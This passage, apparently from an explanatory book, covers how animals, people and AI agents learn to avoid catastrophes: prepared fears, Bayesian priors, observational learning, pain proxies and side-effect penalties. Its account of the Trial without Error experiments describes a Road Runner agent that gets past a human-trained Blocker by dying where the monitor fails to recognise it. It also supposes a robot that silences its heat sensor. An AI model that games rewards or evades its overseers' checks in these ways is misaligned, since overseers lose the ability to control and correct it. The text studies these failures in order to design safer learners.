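| Toy crocodile, but not the rabbit | The crocodile, but not the rabbit |
| Toy rabbit, but not the crocodile | Neither |

The watchers had lived in the laboratory all their lives and had never seen a snake, a crocodile, a rabbit or a flower, real or artificial. They therefore had no experience that would lead them to treat these things differently, and they treated them alike in the tests before the tapes. The toys also could not frighten them by moving or hissing.

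The result in the bottom row of the table also answers the kind of objection that critics had raised against Garcia and Koelling. These monkeys saw the crocodile as often as the others did, and they saw the same displays of terror, but never the two together. If seeing a terrified monkey were enough to make them fear crocodiles, they should have feared this one. They did not, so the monkeys in the row above must have connected the crocodile with the fear they saw.

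Monkeys could see the flowers and learn what they meant, even though they did not learn to fear them. Cook and Mineka showed this by using the flowers and toy snakes from an earlier version of the experiment as signals that food was available. Monkeys learned from the flowers about as quickly as from the snakes.

The psychologist Graham Davey objected that the monkeys on the tapes were actually reacting to a snake. Vervet monkeys react differently to different predators, so the watching monkeys may have recognized the reaction as a snake warning, which would make no sense when directed at flowers. Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a signalling system in rhesus monkeys, and that if the monkeys did have special reactions to snakes, this would only strengthen the evolutionary argument. The second point seems to overlook Davey's suggestion that the monkeys could have learned the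 signals from adults in the laboratory, though it is hard to see how those adults could have taught a snake warning in a building without snakes.

The experiments don't show what the monkeys recognized. Cook and Mineka considered whether the monkeys had a built-in picture of a snake or responded to a few alarming features, but found no clear support for either explanation. They also had little evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys may have feared the toy crocodile because it looked somewhat like a snake.

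### What people learn from pictures and shocks

Experiments on people are less conclusive. In the 1970s Arne Öhman and his colleagues showed people pictures followed by an uncomfortable electric shock and measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. They then kept showing the pictures without the shock. In one experiment, a single shock after a picture of a snake produced a response that lasted through all ten of these later trials, while five shocks after a picture of a house did not.

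In later versions each person saw two pictures of the same kind, such as a snake and a spider or a flower and a mushroom, and only one was followed by a shock. People learned to respond to the right picture about equally fast whatever it showed, but once the shocks stopped, the response faded more slowly for snakes and spiders. The human results supported Seligman's prediction about extinction better than his prediction about speed, although learning may have been too quick in both groups for a difference to appear.

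In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that had tested for this slower fading. Only 10 of the 27 tests gave a statistically significant result. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suspected that journals had published the early successes but not the failures.

In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objected that counting the studies that found an effect is misleading when the studies are small, because small studies often miss a real effect. He looked instead at the p-values of the significant results. If the effect did not exist and journals had published only chance findings, values between 0.04 and 0.05 should be as common as values below 0.01. Most of the values were very small, which suggests a real effect.

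The effect is probably weak, however. Del Giudice estimated that the kind of picture accounted for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in people's responses, and only 1.2% when he left out the studies from Öhman's group. An experiment would need 100 to 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect. The typical study had 54, which gives it a 27% to 54% chance. These figures are rough because many of the papers did not report the numbers he needed. He concluded that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias, but that dismissing it would be premature.

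Newer evidence shows the same pattern for angry faces, which some researchers also regard as an ancestral threat. Ney, Luck and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, combined data from 157 people, who learned to expect a shock after an angry face no faster than after a neutral one. But once the shocks stopped, their response to angry faces took longer to fade. Ney and colleagues also cite experiments in which prepared fears faded when people were told that no more shocks would come, which counts against Seligman's claim that such fears resist argument.

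### Guns, outlets and expectations

If evolution causes the difference, people's responses to modern dangers should be more like their responses to flowers than to snakes, even though everybody knows modern dangers can kill. Ohman and Mineka describe three experiments that compared modern dangers with ancient ones. In one, responses to pictures of electrical outlets faded faster than responses to snakes and spiders. In another, responses to guns faded faster than responses to snakes, although the unpleasant event was a loud noise, which goes better with a gun than with a snake.

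The third experiment used guns pointed straight at the viewer, and people learned to connect these with a loud noise about as well as they connected snakes with a shock. Ohman and Mineka argue that the pointed guns alarmed people before any noise, so the result may not reflect learning. They also accept that a modern object can come to frighten people as snakes do if films and news reports link it with death often enough.

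Davey proposed a simpler explanation for many of these findings. People arrive at the laboratory already expecting harm from snakes, partly because their culture has taught them to, and this expectation affects how they respond to the shocks. On this view, evolution need not have given them any special readiness to learn about snakes.

Experiments on people's expectations give some support to each side. In one design, participants saw 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture at random, so a shock followed each kind of picture a third of the time. Participants who were afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed pictures of those animals.

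Later experiments also asked people beforehand what they expected. They expected more shocks after pictures of damaged electrical outlets, as well as after pictures of snakes or spiders, which fits Davey's view. By the end they had corrected their expectation about the outlets but still overestimated the shocks after snakes or spiders. Even people with a strong fear of damaged outlets did not overestimate the shocks that followed those pictures. The initial expectation alone therefore cannot explain why people corrected one expectation but not the other. But stories about snakes might make an expectation harder to change as well as higher, and every adult participant had heard such stories. The monkeys had not, so the videotapes are better evidence that the bias is inherited.

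Recent events can make people react to a modern danger in the same way. Students did not usually overestimate how often shocks followed a picture of a man holding a knife, but they did after a fellow student was stabbed to death in a widely reported attack, and when a rapist who threatened his victims with a knife was at large on campus.

### Preparedness as a prior

Both explanations give the learner a prior about what is dangerous. Bayes' rule shows how much this prior can matter. It multiplies the prior odds that a cue is dangerous by how many times more probable the observation is if the cue is dangerous than if it is harmless.

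Suppose a dangerous cue leads to illness half the time, while illness follows a harmless cue by coincidence one time in 1,000. A single illness after a cue then multiplies the odds that the cue is dangerous by 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001).

A hypothetical rat starts out giving a new taste a 10% chance of being a sign of illness (odds of 1 to 9) and a new light a 0.1% chance (odds of 1 to 999). It meets them on different days and falls ill once after each.

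| Cue | Belief before | Odds before | Odds after one illness | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 10% | 1 to 9 | 500 to 9 | 98% |
| Light | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 500 to 999 | 33% |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the rat is now nearly certain that the taste predicts illness and still doubts that the light does. A second illness would raise its belief about the light above 99%. The low prior therefore delays the lesson by only one illness, which matters little if the rat recovers but a great deal if the second illness kills it.

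The same prior can also make a fear last longer. Each time a cue appears and no illness follows, the odds that it is dangerous fall by about half. The rat's belief that the taste is dangerous takes nine harmless encounters to fall back below 10%, while its belief about the light takes only three. In this example, the fear of the taste lasts longer only because the belief starts higher.

If the taste and the light appear together before one illness, as they did for Garcia and Koelling's rats, either could be the cause. The rat becomes about 97% sure that the taste caused the illness and only about 1% sure that the light did, because the taste is already enough to explain it.

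Animals do not follow this arithmetic exactly. When Seligman heard about the flu, coincidence became a much more likely explanation. If his chance of falling ill that evening anyway was 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, his belief that the sauce was to blame should have dropped from 98% to about 36%, but he disliked the sauce as much as before. A bias in learning can therefore make a learner ignore information that a good reasoner would use, and a designer who copied the bias into a machine might want to leave that part out.

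### What to prepare a machine for

The delivery robot beside the canal could also start with different priors for different cues. Its designer might make it quick to connect water with electrical faults, and steep slopes or slipping wheels with falls. Suppose the robot then short-circuits in a puddle under a red awning. The prepared robot starts avoiding puddles after this first fault and keeps driving under awnings, whereas a robot that started with the same priors for both cues may need several more faults to learn which one matters.

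A prepared robot starts out suspecting some features of a situation before others, whereas the fear model described earlier does not. It can also keep learning, unlike the evolved instinct network, so it could still discover that awnings were dangerous if enough faults happened under them.

The designer must draw the priors from a source such as accident records or an engineer's knowledge of what water does to electronics, and they must suit the place where the robot will work. Marks and Nesse (1994) argue that people fear ancient dangers such as snakes too much and new ones such as cars too little. Whether a fear of snakes is excessive depends on where a person lives. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* (Landová, Peléšková et al., 2020) cites estimates that snakebites kill between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year, with the highest risk in South and Southeast Asia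 and sub-Saharan Africa. A readiness to fear snakes could save a farmer's life in those regions, but would only make country walks less pleasant for someone who lives where there are no venomous snakes.

If the rat moves to a place where only one new taste in 1,000 is a sign of illness, but still starts from a prior of 10%, a single illness will make it 98% sure that a taste is dangerous, though it will be right only about a third of the time.

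Garcia and Koelling's rats had evolved without exposure to X-rays or saccharin, but their bias still applied because it connects tastes in general with illness in general. It led them to avoid the sweet water, which was harmless, when the radiation had made them ill, so refusing the water did not protect them from the next dose. A broad prior can help a learner respond to new dangers, but only if they cause harm in a similar way to old ones.

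A learner can also blame a prepared cue and miss a new danger that appears beside it. In another experiment by Cook and Mineka, monkeys watched others react fearfully to a snake and flowers at the same time. Afterwards the watchers feared snakes but not flowers. The snake had in fact caused the fear, but the watchers had no way to tell, and would presumably have drawn the same conclusion if the flowers had been deadly. If a faulty battery shuts the robot down on a wet day, the robot may likewise blame the rain and keep using the battery. Raising the prior for every cue would not solve this, because the robot would then suspect everything nearby after a single fault.

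The designer can reduce the problem by giving every cue a prior above zero, since under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. The designer can also let the robot use other information about causes, such as a report that the whole batch of batteries is faulty. Neither measure removes the need for a first lesson. Preparedness can reduce the number of harms a learner needs from several to one, but if that one is fatal, the learner can benefit only if it happens to somebody else. Mineka and her colleagues suspected that wild monkeys came to fear snakes in this way, since cobras live in the same parts of India and few monkeys would have survived a bite.

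## Learning from what happened to others

In 1984 Susan Mineka and her colleagues tested whether young monkeys could learn to fear snakes from their parents. Young laboratory monkeys that lived with snake-fearing parents but had never seen them meet a snake were not afraid of snakes. But when six young monkeys watched their wild-born parents react to real and toy snakes, five quickly developed an intense fear, which had not faded three months later. Cook and Mineka add that young monkeys became more afraid when the parent or other monkey they watched was more frightened.

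No snake had hurt the watchers. Seeing a terrified monkey apparently gave them something alarming to connect with the snake, as a shock does in an ordinary experiment. This works only if the watcher already finds another animal's fear alarming and can work out what that animal is afraid of.

*Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* separated these two steps in 35 pairs of young male friends. In each pair, one friend watched the other receive electric shocks after one signal but never after another. All the watchers reacted strongly to their friends' shocks, but only those who could say which signal came before the shock later responded more to that signal than to the safe one. This suggests that people can be badly shaken by seeing an accident without learning how to avoid the next one.

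A fear can also pass through more than one learner. One of the two monkeys on Cook and Mineka's videotapes had grown up in the laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey. The monkeys that watched the tapes were learning partly from an animal that had no bad experience with snakes either. Each viewer also watched the wild-born monkey, so the experiment does not show how well a second-hand fear spreads by itself.

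### Watching someone stay calm

Watching others can also prevent a fear. Askew, Reynolds and colleagues (2015), in *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, describe an experiment in which Mineka and Cook first let eight monkeys watch others behave calmly around snakes. When these eight later watched frightened monkeys, six did not become afraid, an effect Mineka and Cook called immunization. Monkeys that had earlier seen snakes without a calm companion did learn the fear, although the groups were too small to settle whether seeing snakes this way gives any protection.

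Askew and colleagues tried something similar with 105 children aged 7 to 10, using pictures of two Australian marsupials that few British children know. A third of the children first saw one of the animals ten times beside happy faces, a third saw it ten times alone, and the rest did not see it. All the children then saw the animal beside scared faces. Those who had not seen it beforehand became more afraid of it and placed a toy figure of themselves further from its picture. The other two groups did not, so seeing the animal alone was enough to prevent these effects in children, though it had not been enough for the monkeys.

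Watching others stay calm around something can immunize a learner against fearing it later, whether or not it is dangerous. A young monkey that has often watched an unusually bold adult sit near a cobra may not learn to fear cobras when it later sees another monkey scream at one. Similarly, a robot that learns from experienced workers could pick up their ease around a machine without the skill that keeps them safe.

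### Being told

People can also learn to fear something by being told about it. In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three groups of adults. One group received mild shocks while seeing a picture of a certain face, another watched somebody else receive them, and the third was only told that the face would come with a shock. All three groups later responded to the face with similar increases in skin conductance.

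Olsson and Phelps also showed the face so briefly, followed at once by another picture, that people did not consciously see it. Those who had felt or watched the shocks still responded, but those who had only heard about them did not. A spoken warning may therefore depend on a person noticing the danger and remembering the warning, which could be too slow in an emergency.

A warning can also change how a learner responds to its first bad experience. Field and Storksen-Coulson gave children aged 6 to 8 threatening information about an unfamiliar animal. A bad encounter with that animal then affected the children more than a bad encounter with an animal they had heard nothing about.

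Reassuring words were less effective in another experiment by Askew and colleagues, with 56 children. Each child read one of three leaflets. One explained that people sometimes fear harmless things because they have seen someone else fear them, another gave unthreatening facts about the marsupials, and the third was about Greek gods. The children then saw one of the animals beside scared faces, and their fear of it increased by about the same amount whichever leaflet they had read. Askew and colleagues suggest that reassurance works better when it is learned in the same way as the fear, so a child who learned a fear by watching others may need to see someone stay calm.

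Instructions and demonstrations may be about equally good for teaching someone how to prevent a harm. In *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, people who already feared a signal learned to cancel the shock that followed it, either from instructions or from a video of someone doing so. Both groups then gave the same response to new signals of a similar size, and gave it more often when the size was closer to the original.

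### Dangers that share only a category

Avoidance can also spread between things that do not look alike, as Augustson and Dougher (1997) showed in *The transfer of avoidance evoking functions through stimulus equivalence classes*. According to Krypotos and colleagues, participants first learned to sort eight stimuli into two arbitrary groups, with A1, B1, C1 and D1 in one and A2, B2, C2 and D2 in the other. For example, a participant saw A1, picked one of three other stimuli, and read "correct" if it belonged to the same group.

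The experimenters then paired B1 with a shock and B2 with no shock, and participants learned to prevent the shock by pressing a button. Finally, participants saw the remaining stimuli. C1 and D1 had never come before a shock, but participants pressed the button more often for them than for C2 and D2.

A shared name can create such a group. A traveller who falls ill after eating one mushroom may avoid every other mushroom that local people call by the same name, however different they look. This could save the traveller's life if the name refers to a poisonous family, but would waste good food if it only means "grows under oaks". Reassurance can spread in the same way. In 1994 Dougher and colleagues paired every member of a group with shock, then repeatedly showed one member without it. All eight participants also stopped responding to the other members. Similarly, a traveller who eats one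 of the mushrooms safely could come to trust a deadly one with the same name.

### Lessons from an artificial parent

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) gives an artificial agent a fear based on a few examples. The agent has to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, it dies and the run ends. Dying carries no penalty, so an agent that has not yet found the goal gets no reward whether it dies or keeps walking, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to stay out of the road.

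The method has four steps:

1. The researchers record 38 dangerous sequences, in which the agent takes three steps towards the road, and 38 safe ones, in which it moves in other directions. They treat these as lessons from a parent whom the agent fully trusts.
2. A neural network with a memory learns to distinguish the two kinds.
3. While the agent explores, the network turns its last three views into a list of numbers, *e*, and compares this with the lists in its memory, *m*:

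   similarity = (e · m) ÷ (|e| × |m|)

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The network uses these similarities to estimate the probability that the agent is repeating a dangerous sequence. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the agent loses reward.

The network compares sequences because a single picture of a road does not show whether the agent is walking towards it or past it. Sanchez and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to travel near other cars, so the sight of one should not by itself count as a danger.

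Each version trained for 1,000 runs of up to 150 steps. A run also ended if the agent reached the goal, but this was so rare that the length of a run mostly reflects how long the agent survived.

| Agent | Average steps per run |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear based on single pictures | 61 |
| Fear based on sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear based on sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear based on sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 |

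The best version survived about 18% longer than the agent with no fear. With the threshold at 0.95, only close copies of the parent's examples triggered the fear, and the agent died slightly sooner than the agent with no fear. The agent that feared single pictures did worst because its penalty never stopped completely, so it could reduce its total penalty by dying early. A designer who adds a fear penalty therefore has to make sure the agent can escape it by moving to safety.

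The lessons delayed death somewhat, but none of these agents learned the task. Their average reward from the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a policy already known to be good. Sanchez and colleagues partly blame the underlying algorithm, which explores too little.

### A person who blocks the mistake

A person can also step in when an agent is about to make a mistake. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this with three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty, so it could learn to avoid the catastrophe without causing it.

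After about four and a half hours, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, which they called the Blocker, on the person's decisions, and it permanently took over monitoring the agent. They made it cautious enough to block some harmless actions so that it would miss as few dangerous ones as possible.

The method worked for simple catastrophes. The researchers defined a catastrophe in *Pong* as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* as shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The *Pong* Blocker even stopped an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

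The *Pong* agent never became safe by itself. Even after mastering the game, it tried to enter the zone about once every 100 games. These attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. Turning off the randomness alone did not help, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the danger, as the DQN on the hill did.

*Road Runner* was harder. The player is a bird that a coyote chases, and the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. But an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of that level, where it earned more points than on the next one. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not block this, probably because the scene looked unlike its training examples, and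 the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

The agent tried many actions, and learning strengthened those that earned points, including any that the Blocker failed to recognize as deadly. This could happen without the agent needing to know that the Blocker existed. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. Deaths fell to one per 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but that is still far too many if a death is final.

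Human attention sets another limit. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person needs to spend with this formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, about one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts. At that rate, collecting them takes about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt. Collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days, so teaching a Blocker about a danger takes longer when the agent is already better at avoiding it.

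Also, a last-moment correction could prevent every catastrophe in these games. An overseer would need much more skill to block a mistake whose consequences appear hundreds of frames later.

Robotics researchers have since found other uses for human interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that penalizes the robot when a person takes over, so the robot can learn even if the person's correction is not very good. In the paper's own method, a second agent learns when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A human can still take over if that agent fails.

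### What a demonstrator's care reveals

A person who blocks an action shows that the action is unacceptable. A learner that only watches an expert has to infer why the expert avoids something. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for rewards that would make the expert's behaviour sensible, but many rewards usually fit. For example, people take much the same detour round a puddle as round an open manhole, so the detour alone doesn't show how bad stepping in would be.

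In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) looked for the missing information in how carefully the expert moves. They used a small grid with a cliff along one side, where a player sometimes slips in a random direction. The player chooses a level of care, c, and moves as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ. Each extra level carries the same penalty and halves the chance of slipping.

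A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that each level costs 1 point, that one slip in four beside the cliff leads over the edge, and that a fall costs L points. Raising care from level c − 1 to level c makes a slip less likely by 2⁻ᶜ, and so saves L × 2⁻ᶜ ÷ 4 points on average. The next level saves half as much. An expert who stops at level c must think that this level was worth its 1 point and the next one would not be, which is true if

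4 × 2ᶜ < L < 8 × 2ᶜ

An expert who moves along the edge at level 3 therefore thinks a fall loses between 32 and 64 points. An expert at level 10 thinks it loses between 4,096 and 8,192. The two might take exactly the same route, so a learner that ignored their level of care could not tell a small loss from a disaster. If 10 is the highest level available, however, the learner knows only that L is above 4,096.

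Hanslope and Aitchison applied a standard method without care levels to 10,000 runs by a computer-generated expert. The method located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With care levels, 100 such runs were enough to reveal how severe the penalty was. One of the researchers then played ten runs, holding down a key for longer to move more carefully. The estimates from these runs varied considerably but still showed that falling was very bad.

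The standard method used a different kind of expert and a world without slips, so the difference in the number of runs is only a rough guide to how much the care levels help. The human player also stated the level of care. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that a robot could judge care from a person's speed instead, but people also slow down when they are tired or lost.

### What others cannot show

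All three methods, like the robot's practice in a harness, depend on someone who already knows the danger. Otherwise, nobody will show fear of it, block it or slow down near it.

Learners can also pick up false fears from others. In *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears* (Askew, Dunne and colleagues, 2013), 64 children saw pictures of either marsupials or harmless flowers, some beside scared faces. The children then placed a figure of themselves on a model nature reserve, on average 42 cm from the picture they had seen with scared faces and 21 cm from the other. The effect was about as strong for flowers as for marsupials. Cook and Mineka's monkeys had not learned to fear flowers, so whatever protected the monkeys from this mistake did not protect the children. An artificial learner would lack such protection unless its designer supplied it. A Blocker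 copies its overseer's needless interventions along with the necessary ones, and the two kinds look the same on a grid.

Demonstrators who always stay well clear of a danger reveal little about where it begins. If the canal-side delivery robot learns from workers who never go within five metres of the water, it can't tell whether the danger starts at four metres or at the edge. How carefully the workers move doesn't help either, because they have no reason to be careful five metres away. If the robot drifts to within two metres, it has no example of how to get back. DAgger, an older method that *UniIntervene++* describes, addresses this by having an expert say what to do in the situations that the learner itself gets into. The robot would then have to get close to the water during training, with somebody ready to catch it.

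A learner that hears only from survivors can't tell how dangerous something was. Suppose that 100 people set out across a frozen lake and ten drown. A newcomer on the far shore can talk only to the 90 who crossed, and their accounts would be the same if the ice had been perfectly sound and all 100 had made it. To estimate the risk, the newcomer has to find out how many people set out. A robot that learns only from recordings of completed deliveries has the same problem. Accident reports and other human writing about mistakes can supply some of the missing cases, but only those where somebody noticed the death and worked out its cause.

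## Signals that stand in for the catastrophe

A person walking towards lava for the first time can discover that it is dangerous without touching it or hearing about anyone who did. The heat becomes painful while the lava is still some distance away, and stepping back brings relief. Heat is a proxy signal for death by lava. A proxy signal is something survivable that tends to come before or accompany a catastrophe, and that a learner can learn from instead of the catastrophe itself.

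Solomon's dogs also had a warning, but the light meant nothing to them until shocks had followed it. Heat is unpleasant from the start, so ordinary trial and error can work. A designer could give a robot a thermometer and subtract points according to how much heat reaches it. Halving the distance to a small pool of lava roughly quadruples this heat, so a robot that loses 1 point a second at eight metres loses about 4 at four metres and 16 at two. Because the penalty grows with each step towards the lava, a standard algorithm can teach the robot to keep away using only experiences that it survives.

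A useful signal has to come early enough to act on. If a robot needs three metres to stop, a sensor that detects lava only from two metres away won't help it. The signal also has to be correlated with the harm, because a robot whose thermometer reacts as strongly to sunlit rocks as to lava will waste time avoiding rocks. And the learner must not be able to end the signal except by escaping the danger. If wrapping the thermometer in foil lowers the reading, the robot could learn to do that instead of backing away from the lava.

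Even a signal with all these properties may not reflect how bad the catastrophe is. One metre from the lava, the robot loses 64 points a second. If fetching a tool from there takes five seconds and earns 500 points, the robot gains 180 points by going, although one slip would destroy it. Its experience of heat will not show that the penalty is too low, because it has never slipped. The designer has to know what lava does to robots and set the penalty accordingly.

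### People who feel no pain

Pain does for animals what the thermometer does for the robot. A burnt fingertip heals, but the movement that caused it is similar to one that could cause a fatal burn.

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (2024) describes a boy whose family discovered his condition at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body and he seemed to feel nothing. He later bit himself and knocked his head, and fractured his skull several times without pain. At 18 months his understanding was normal for his age. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had lost a toe and part of a finger. Normal intelligence had not made up for the lack of pain in either boy.

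Some of these injuries seem to come from unchecked exploration. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many of the wounds in such children largely to curiosity. Normally, a child who bites a finger to see what happens feels pain at once and stops. Pain also makes people rest an injury. The same report describes a nine-year-old girl whose elbow had been deformed but painless for five years, and notes that broken bones in these patients often fail to join. A child who felt the fracture would probably have stopped using the arm.

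*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) cites earlier observations suggesting that nearly 20% of children with one form of the condition died before the age of three. But these children also sweat very little, and overheating can kill them, so missing pain cannot account for all the deaths. Case reports may also over-represent patients with unusually severe injuries. Survival has improved with earlier diagnosis and close supervision, so other people can partly replace pain by watching for danger on the child's behalf.

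### Fear that fades as the world becomes predictable

A learner that has been hurt has to decide how much the pain should count against nearby rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards and punishments together, so a large enough reward can cancel any punishment. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues propose keeping a separate record of punishments and letting it affect choices most when the learner is uncertain.

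Their model has an instrumental system, which estimates the expected total reward, Q(s, a), as the DQN did. Beside it, a Pavlovian fear system learns only from punishments. If a step brings reward R, the fear system receives

p = −min(R, 0)

A gain of 5 therefore counts as 0, and a loss of 3 counts as 3. The fear system uses these numbers to estimate how much punishment lies ahead:

Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + α(p + γVₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s))

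This is the critic's rule from the actor-critic, except that a high value now stands for strong fear. The agent then scores its possible actions, with ω between 0 and 1 as the weight of fear:

score for withdrawing = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × Vₚ(s)

score for anything else = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a)

The agent usually takes the action with the highest score. Suppose that reaching past a hot crack for a tool has a Q of 2, withdrawing has a Q of 0, and Vₚ is 3. With ω at 0.1, reaching scores 1.8 and withdrawing scores 0.3. With ω at 0.5, reaching scores 1.0 and withdrawing scores 1.5, so the agent will withdraw more often. The two scores are equal when ω is 0.4.

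The agent sets ω by keeping a running average, Ω, of the size of its recent prediction errors, ignoring whether they were pleasant or unpleasant:

Ω ← (1 − k)Ω + k|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The number k sets how fast the average changes, and κ converts the average into the weight ω. This weight rises when outcomes keep surprising the agent, which gives fear more influence, and falls as the agent learns to predict them.

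Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where the goal was worth 1 point, painful squares took away 0.1, and one move in ten went astray. They compared agents with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with one whose weight could change. The agent with a weight of 0.5 suffered less pain while learning than the one with 0.1, but took more steps to reach the goal. The 0.9 agent did badly on both measures because it stopped heading for the goal and wandered until it came across it. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the 0.5 agent and much quicker. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because the stray moves kept surprising it.

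Mahajan and colleagues tuned k and κ for each grid, so the result shows that good settings exist, but not that an agent would find them. They also accept that an ordinary agent with a greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly. If a learner's first mistake could be catastrophic, the starting values matter more than either of these limitations. The fear values and Ω both started at zero, so the agent became cautious only after something had surprised it. Earlier training on the same grid, with only punishments, had taught it which way to withdraw. Starting at zero is reasonable when a mistake loses a tenth of a point, but near lava a designer would have to supply both the fear and the initial uncertainty.

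Ω also measures surprise rather than danger. A robot that had worked beside lava for a year without incident would give its fear very little weight, even though the lava would still be just as deadly.

To look for the same flexibility in people, the researchers put 28 volunteers in a virtual sea. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour, the volunteer either touched it or drew back a hand, and sometimes a painful electric shock followed. Touching jellyfish of one colour prevented the shock 80% of the time, and drawing back from another colour worked equally well. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock was 50% whatever the volunteer did during the first half of the experiment. In the second half, one of these colours became safer to touch and the other safer to avoid. If fear has more influence under uncertainty, people should draw back too readily at first and less so later.

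The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Guessing would have led to about 120, and perfect choices to about 66. Direct measures of how often and how quickly people drew back showed no statistically significant effect of fear. The evidence for an effect comes from fitting several models to each person's choices. The model with a changing fear weight fitted best, and it also did best when the researchers included reaction times. But allowing for a general preference, which for most people was to touch the jellyfish, improved the fit more than letting the fear weight change. Uncertainty also fell throughout the experiment, so practice or boredom could have produced some of the same pattern.

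### How often an alarm should be false

Withdrawing also has a drawback, even when the learner only goes without the tool. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse worked out how readily a defence should respond. He called the result the smoke detector principle because people put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast.

Suppose that turning back always loses C points and always prevents the harm, while carrying on into real danger loses L points. If the probability of danger is p, carrying on loses an average of pL. The learner should therefore turn back when

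pL > C, or p > C ÷ L

If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as turning back, this threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger. At that probability, 999 out of 1,000 alarms are false, but ignoring all 1,000 would lead to one catastrophe on average, which is as bad as turning back 1,000 times. When the probability is 1 in 100, 99% of alarms are still false, but ignoring them loses ten times as much on average as obeying them.

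Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations, which showed false alarms vastly outnumbering real dangers whenever a defence takes little effort. A 2004 version of the calculation, in his contribution to *What's Your Law?*, adds up the expected losses from all the harms a defence might prevent. If the defence works only partly, the danger must be more probable to justify it. For example, if turning back prevents only half the loss, the danger has to be twice as probable before turning back is worthwhile.

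A good signal reduces false alarms by separating the dangerous cases from the rest. Suppose that one patch of ground in 1,000 hides lava under a thin crust, and that a robot with no thermometer is exactly at the threshold for turning back on every patch. With a thermometer that is 20 times as likely to read "hot" over thin crust as over solid rock, a hot reading raises the probability of danger to about 2% by Bayes' rule, and the robot should turn back. If a cool reading is 20 times less likely over thin crust than over solid rock, it lowers the probability to about 0.005%, and the robot can carry on.

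A learner that becomes a little less responsive after each false alarm could stop responding before a real one comes. After 1,000 alarms that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, there is still about a 37% chance that all of them were false.

People are fairly resistant to this kind of fading. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics* reports an experiment in which people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They avoided it less when the rewards were high and as the task went on, but many still avoided it at the end, although nothing unpleasant had followed it in 324 trials. By the rule of three, that many trials without harm show only that the risk is below about 0.9%. If a harm is 1,000 times as bad as avoiding it, avoidance is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. Such persistence would therefore make sense near lava, but it mostly wastes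 rewards when the harm is as mild as those researchers can use in a laboratory.

### Fewer options as a warning

A thermometer can warn a robot of lava, but a designer cannot install a sensor for every possible disaster. Irreversible harms all leave fewer things possible afterwards. A smashed vase can no longer hold flowers, and a melted robot can no longer go anywhere. A learner that could measure its loss of options might avoid many harms that its designer never listed.

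Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a penalty. They define R(x; y) as how easily an agent in state x can reach state y. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there eventually and 0 if it cannot. The agent compares its current state, s, with a baseline state, b, such as the one it started in. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states z:

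d = average over z of max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The agent then receives its ordinary reward minus βd, where β sets how much lost options matter. Banning irreversible actions would be too strict, since some ordinary tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

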